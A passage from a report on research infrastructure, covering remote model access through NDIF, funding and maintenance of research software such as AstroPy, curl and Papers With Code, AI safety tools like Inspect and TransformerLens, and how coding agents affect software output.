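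Both experiments used services that were already open to paying customers, so they are weak arguments for refusing the same access to known academics. Companies could fairly answer that deeper access creates larger risks, that checking applicants takes staff, and that an outsider who can read a model's activations could learn commercial secrets about how the company trained it.

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, David Bau (2024), who leads NDIF, argues for a middle way between secret models and published weights. He accepts that nobody can recall a published model, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make abusive images of children after its release. He proposes that researchers send experiments to a model on a secure server without holding the weights. A neutral host could run the server, so that neither the model's owner nor a competitor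 would see what the researchers were doing.

The server would also limit how much data leaves it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. If the server sent out at most 100 kilobytes a second to all its users together, someone who took over the entire connection would need about 230 days to copy the weights. The same limit would also hinder research. In Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, one layer's activations take up about 33 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word), so all the users together could download one layer's activations for only about three tokens a second. They would have to do nearly all their analysis on the server. The NDIF software allows this, but the European users who waited half an hour for downloads were evidently not working that way.

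Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt the system, which they say would not require giving up model weights, but NDIF itself hosts only open models. The main obstacle is probably that companies have too little incentive to give access, since a company that opens its model to outside inspection bears the whole expense and risks embarrassment. Safety researchers also object to companies deciding who may examine their models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and his colleagues proposed a partial remedy, asking companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. This would protect people who already have access but would not expand access.

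### Research per unit of compute

None of these facilities seems to have published how much research it produces per GPU-hour. They report users, projects and examples, and the Center for AI Safety also publishes the number of papers its cluster has supported. Some of those papers might have been written anyway, using rented machines.

The closest evidence concerns university supercomputers in general. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (2015), by Amy Apon and her colleagues, compared American universities with and without their own supercomputers. Having one was associated with more efficient research in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. Few historians use supercomputers, so the result for history suggests that the machines were partly a sign of a well-run or wealthy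 university. The study also predates the boom in deep learning, which greatly increased computer scientists' demand for computing.

NAIRR could use records it already collects to choose better award sizes. It gives some good proposals less computing time than they requested, often because a machine is full rather than because the proposal is weak. Researchers could compare these projects with similarly rated ones that received their full request. Suppose full awards averaged 20,000 GPU-hours and four useful results, and partial awards averaged 10,000 hours and three results. The second 10,000 hours would then have added only one result, and the programme would do better to give smaller awards to more teams. If partial awards averaged only one result, it should give larger awards to fewer teams.

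## Who pays for and maintains research software

Software needs upkeep for as long as people use it, and the work often falls to a researcher whose grant was for something else. For *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, Carver, Weber and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,149 people, nearly all in the United States. Of the 710 who described what they put in grant proposals, 48% had asked for money to develop new software and 29% for money to maintain it. Carver and colleagues were somewhat surprised that as many as 29% had asked for maintenance money. They did not ask the others why they had left it out, but applicants may expect such a request to weaken a proposal.

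Research careers do little to reward software work. Among respondents who mainly did research, or combined it with programming, only 21% thought that someone whose main job was software had a chance of advancement. Among full-time developers the figure was 42%, though only 57 of them answered. Respondents also wanted to spend less of their software time on testing and debugging, which make up much of maintenance, and more on design and coding. The survey invitation went to more than 73,000 holders of federal grants, who could pass it on. Only a small minority replied, and they may have cared about software more than most.

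*Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024) summarises an international survey from 2022 with 1,324 responses. It reports that 53% of projects had a "bus factor" of one, meaning that they would stall if a single person left, and another 26% had a bus factor of two. People often leave universities because students graduate and contracts end. Some universities have tried to keep them by creating proper jobs, and *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026) describes Princeton's attempt.

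### How long research code lasts

Ana Trisovic and her colleagues tried to rerun more than 9,000 R programs that researchers had deposited in Harvard's public data archive. They report in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022) that 74% stopped with an error. After an automatic clean-up of problems such as references to folders on the author's own computer, 56% still failed. Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen (2024) ran a similar test on notebooks (files that mix code with text and results) from biomedical papers. Of the 15,817 notebooks that listed the software they needed, 1,203 (8%) ran to the end.

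Much of this code had probably never run on any machine but its author's, so these figures do not measure decay alone. They also mostly cover code that records a single analysis, which few people would want to maintain. The evidence on software meant for reuse is mixed. *Infrastructure Engineering* (2024) cites a small study in which development of much research software stopped soon after publication. But *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) finds that scientific projects outlast similar non-scientific ones. Both findings can hold if most software of any kind is abandoned early.

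### Why grants favour new tools and users do not pay

Jensen and Katz (2025), in *Evolving funding strategies for research software*, surveyed 36 people at 30 research funders. Several blamed poor support for maintenance on the standard grant, which is short and rewards novelty. A panel choosing between a new method and three years of bug fixes will usually pick the method, because its job is to fund discoveries. *Windows on the Universe* (2024), a white paper on astronomy, argues that maintenance proposals "inevitably lose out" in ordinary competitions and need separate funding.

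In April 2019 astronomers published the first picture of a black hole, made with Matplotlib, a free plotting library, and related tools. Five days later, as *Nature* reported that year, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) rejected a proposal to support these tools, on the grounds that it lacked sufficient impact.

Individual users have little reason to pay for the upkeep of research software, so they leave it to others. The developers of AstroPy, a package that astronomers use to analyse observations, estimated that rewriting it would cost about $8.5 million and that the package was worth about $1.5 million a year to astronomy. If 5,000 astronomers shared that benefit equally, each would gain $300 a year, enough to hire a programmer for only a few hours.

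Widely used software outside research has the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Dirk Lemstra has written nearly all the recent code for ImageMagick, an image-processing library used by many websites and apps, even though researchers have found hundreds of security problems in it. Donations help a little. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, lets users sponsor maintainers, and Help Net Security's *Open-source maintainers still work underfunded as sponsorship crosses $100 million* (2026) reports more than 70,000 recipients. They have received an average of about $1,400 each since 2019, although sponsorships are growing quickly and companies now supply nearly 40% of the money.

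### The closure of Papers With Code

When a resource depends on one company or one person, maintenance can stop abruptly. Volunteers took over Gym after OpenAI neglected it. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a library many programs use to read XML files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income.

Papers With Code, Meta's catalogue of machine learning papers, datasets and benchmark scores, closed in July 2025, on the 24th or 25th according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. CodeSOTA wants to replace the catalogue, so it has an interest in stressing the loss, but its list of what disappeared is specific. Users lost the live leaderboards, and programs could no longer fetch papers, datasets or scores through the site's public interface. CodeSOTA found no single replacement for that interface and pointed users to several services instead.

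Students depended on the site to find the best method for a task, and researchers depended on it to study the field itself. Koch and colleagues used it to study dataset use, and Ott and colleagues used it to study benchmarks. Nobody can extend either study past July 2025 from the same source.

The old data from Papers with Code are still public, according to Coursera. It quotes an undated post by Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, that counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. The catalogue must have grown well beyond that, since Koch and colleagues drew on 26,535 papers from it in 2021. But Meta stopped paying for people to read new papers and enter their results.

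### What dedicated funders have achieved

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, ran what it believes was the largest programme for maintaining scientific software. The programme, Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS), began in 2019 and gave projects between $100,000 and $400,000 over two years. They could spend the money on maintenance, documentation and looking after contributors (Strasser and Hertweck, 2024, *Five years of supporting open source software*). Recipients include the gene-analysis package Seurat, whose spread Donoho observed; the brain-imaging package nibabel; and OpenFold, the open copy of AlphaFold 2.

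Of the grantees who answered a survey by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), 95% called its funding very or extremely important to their project's success, and 85% said the same of its support for their main maintainers. NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, hired a community manager and reported a striking difference for its maintainers. But grantees have good reason to praise a funder that might fund them again, and the survey had no comparison group of projects that CZI turned down. CZI's *How Open Source Software Is Transforming Biomedicine* (2024) also points out that DeepMind developed AlphaFold using six tools supported by CZI's Essential Open Source Software for Science grants. These included NumPy and SciPy, which were mature long before the grants began in 2019, so AlphaFold is evidence of how useful the tools are but weak evidence of what the grants added.

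A study of German public money comes closer to a fair test. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which the government set up in 2022 and later turned into an agency, signs maintenance contracts worth at least €50,000. Laia Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, compared four funded projects, including the download tool curl and Python's package index, with a weighted mix of 62 similar repositories that got nothing. Help Net Security's *What public money does to open-source projects* (2026) reports her results:

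| Measure | Effect of funding |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | Up about 144% |
| New issues (reported faults and requests) | More than doubled |
| Closed issues | No clear change |
| Contributors | No clear change |
| Releases | No clear change |

The estimates have wide margins of error, and the agency was studying its own programme. They suggest that funding lets existing maintainers do much more but does not bring in new ones, so a project that depends on one person may still do so when the contract ends. Some EOSS grantees did report recruiting contributors, perhaps because CZI paid for community managers as well as code.

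CZI has since wound down much of this work. Biohub's meetings for grantees ended after 2025 (Biohub, *Open Science Community Calls*), and its open-science guides were to get no updates after February 2026 (Biohub, *Governance*). Lake (2026) reported in *Fortune* that CZI was cutting about 70 jobs, roughly 8% of its staff, to concentrate on AI for biomedical research.

The team behind EOSS has continued the programme elsewhere. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) announced a successor in May with $20 million from Biohub, CZI's research organisation, and Wellcome, a British health charity. It puts EOSS's final total at $58 million over six rounds for more than 230 projects. On 30 November, Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) named 18 projects that will share $10.1 million over two years. They will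 get an average of about $560,000 each, compared with about $250,000 under EOSS, but the fund's yearly spending so far is about half that of EOSS. An office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined in October to help plan future investment, though Open Source for Science Fund (2026) gives no sum.

Governments have added some money. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Announcing the 19 projects funded through the Research Software Maintenance Fund* covers the second round of a British scheme, and *CODE beyond FAIR* lists the German Research Foundation among the first public agencies to offer maintenance grants. The NSF expects to spend $40 million on its current call for open-source ecosystems, which supports organisations built around existing products. One funder told Jensen and Katz that it would let grant holders pass part of their money to the teams that maintain the software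 they use. That would reduce free-riding, because users would choose whom to pay.

Funders rate these schemes highly. Of the 43 ratings that Jensen and Katz collected, 37 were "successful" or "very successful" and the other six were neutral. But the respondents were judging their own programmes, and the survey had sought out funders already interested in software.

### Who maintains AI safety software

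AI safety research depends on a few tools that are funded and maintained in very different ways. Inspect, an evaluation toolkit, probably has the most secure backing, because Britain's AI Security Institute employs many of the people who build it. A team at Northeastern University maintains NNsight and the shared server that runs experiments written with it, largely with a $9 million NSF grant from 2024. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up what parts of a model respond to, relies on a small team and on donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks.

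TransformerLens shows how much research software can depend on individuals. After its creator, Neel Nanda, joined Google DeepMind, Joseph Bloom and later Bryce Meyer took over its maintenance. The handovers worked, but each needed somebody willing to do a job that brings little academic credit. Newer versions of the library load models through Hugging Face's software instead of keeping a separate rewritten copy of each design. This greatly reduces maintenance but makes the library more dependent on a company that Nvidia has agreed to buy.

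Evaluation groups have started to consolidate around Inspect. METR moved to it after publishing its own platform for testing AI agents, Vivaria, and Apollo Research also switched. As more groups adopt Inspect, more would be affected if the British government, which funds it, changed its priorities. Interpretability researchers still choose among several overlapping libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found little difference in speed between them, so merging them would mostly save maintainers' time, while users would have to rewrite their experiments.

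Calls for proposals in AI safety are mostly for research. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest private funder, offered about $40 million across 21 areas. One was benchmarks for interpretability, but none was maintaining existing libraries. A maintainer could perhaps have applied under another heading, and funders also make grants outside their public calls. The new Open Source for Science Fund is unlikely to help these maintainers, because its first round covers only the life sciences.

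### The case for letting tools follow research

Some researchers would rather fund science and let the tools grow out of it. The strongest evidence for their view is caBIG, a network of software and databases that the US National Cancer Institute began in 2004. By 2011 the institute had spent at least $350 million on it, and a panel of outside scientists found that most of the tools had had far less impact than the spending warranted. Some competed with established commercial products, and the institute could not afford to support them all indefinitely. It closed the programme soon afterwards.

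Many smaller resources also see little use, including about half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues followed. By contrast, a researcher built TransformerLens because he needed it for his own work, and a tool that solves its author's problem has at least one user before anyone else funds it.

This is a good argument against building large systems in advance, but a weaker one against maintaining tools people already use. The Open Source for Science Fund asks applicants for specialised tools to show that life scientists have adopted them, which should keep out most projects like caBIG. The rule still favours tools that gained users early, and it cannot help a field that lacks a tool because nobody could afford to write the first version.

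### Whether coding agents change the calculation

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, could reduce this problem if they made software cheap enough. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI coding tools on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows output after adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

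| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and publish it. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of code and human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one does little to replace the other. If the two have equal weight, assumed here only for illustration, output at a single stage is (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). With effort fixed at 1, increasing code from 1 to 2.8 raises output from 1 to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

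Demirer and colleagues followed four marketplaces. The number of new apps multiplied in some of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were of poor quality or whether users had not found them yet.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. The study found no difference in earlier trends between adopters and their matches, which is reassuring. Estimates still vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised contributions to online code by only 3.6%, an average that includes people who hardly use it. A randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite found that agents made experienced developers 19% slower. That trial used tools from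 early 2025, which are now out of date, but its subjects, like maintainers, worked on mature projects they knew well.

The fixed-cost model gives a rough idea of how cheaper code affects the case for sharing tools. In the earlier example, twelve teams were enough to justify shared tools that cost 100 units to build. Suppose agents cut the cost of a team's own tools from 10 units to 3. Sharing then saves each team 2 units, down from 9. If the cost of the shared version also falls by 70%, to 30 units, it takes 15 teams to cover it, but if testing, documentation and support for outside users keep that cost at 60, it takes 30 teams. Agents may also make shared tools quicker to learn, which would strengthen the case for sharing.

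Small conveniences are the most likely features to move from shared libraries into private code. Benchmarks are different, because their value comes from everyone running the same test. AI agents could easily fix the mismatched library versions that Chu and colleagues encountered in safety benchmarks, but they would also make private repairs more common, which would leave researchers with scores they can't compare.

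AI is adding to maintainers' work. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended its payments for reported security flaws after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. The Python Software Foundation, which runs the site that distributes Python packages, spent about 69% more on cloud hosting than a year earlier, according to Sentry's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*. Sentry, a software company that campaigns for firms to pay maintainers, attributes much of the rise to AI-written projects and agents that install packages automatically. The 37 companies in its campaign have paid $8.4 million in two years.

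The attempt to revive Papers With Code has the same division of labour on a small scale. Niels, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, uses AI agents to read papers in bulk and build leaderboards from them, then checks the results himself. When he announced the project, he had covered only prominent papers that he already knew had the best scores.
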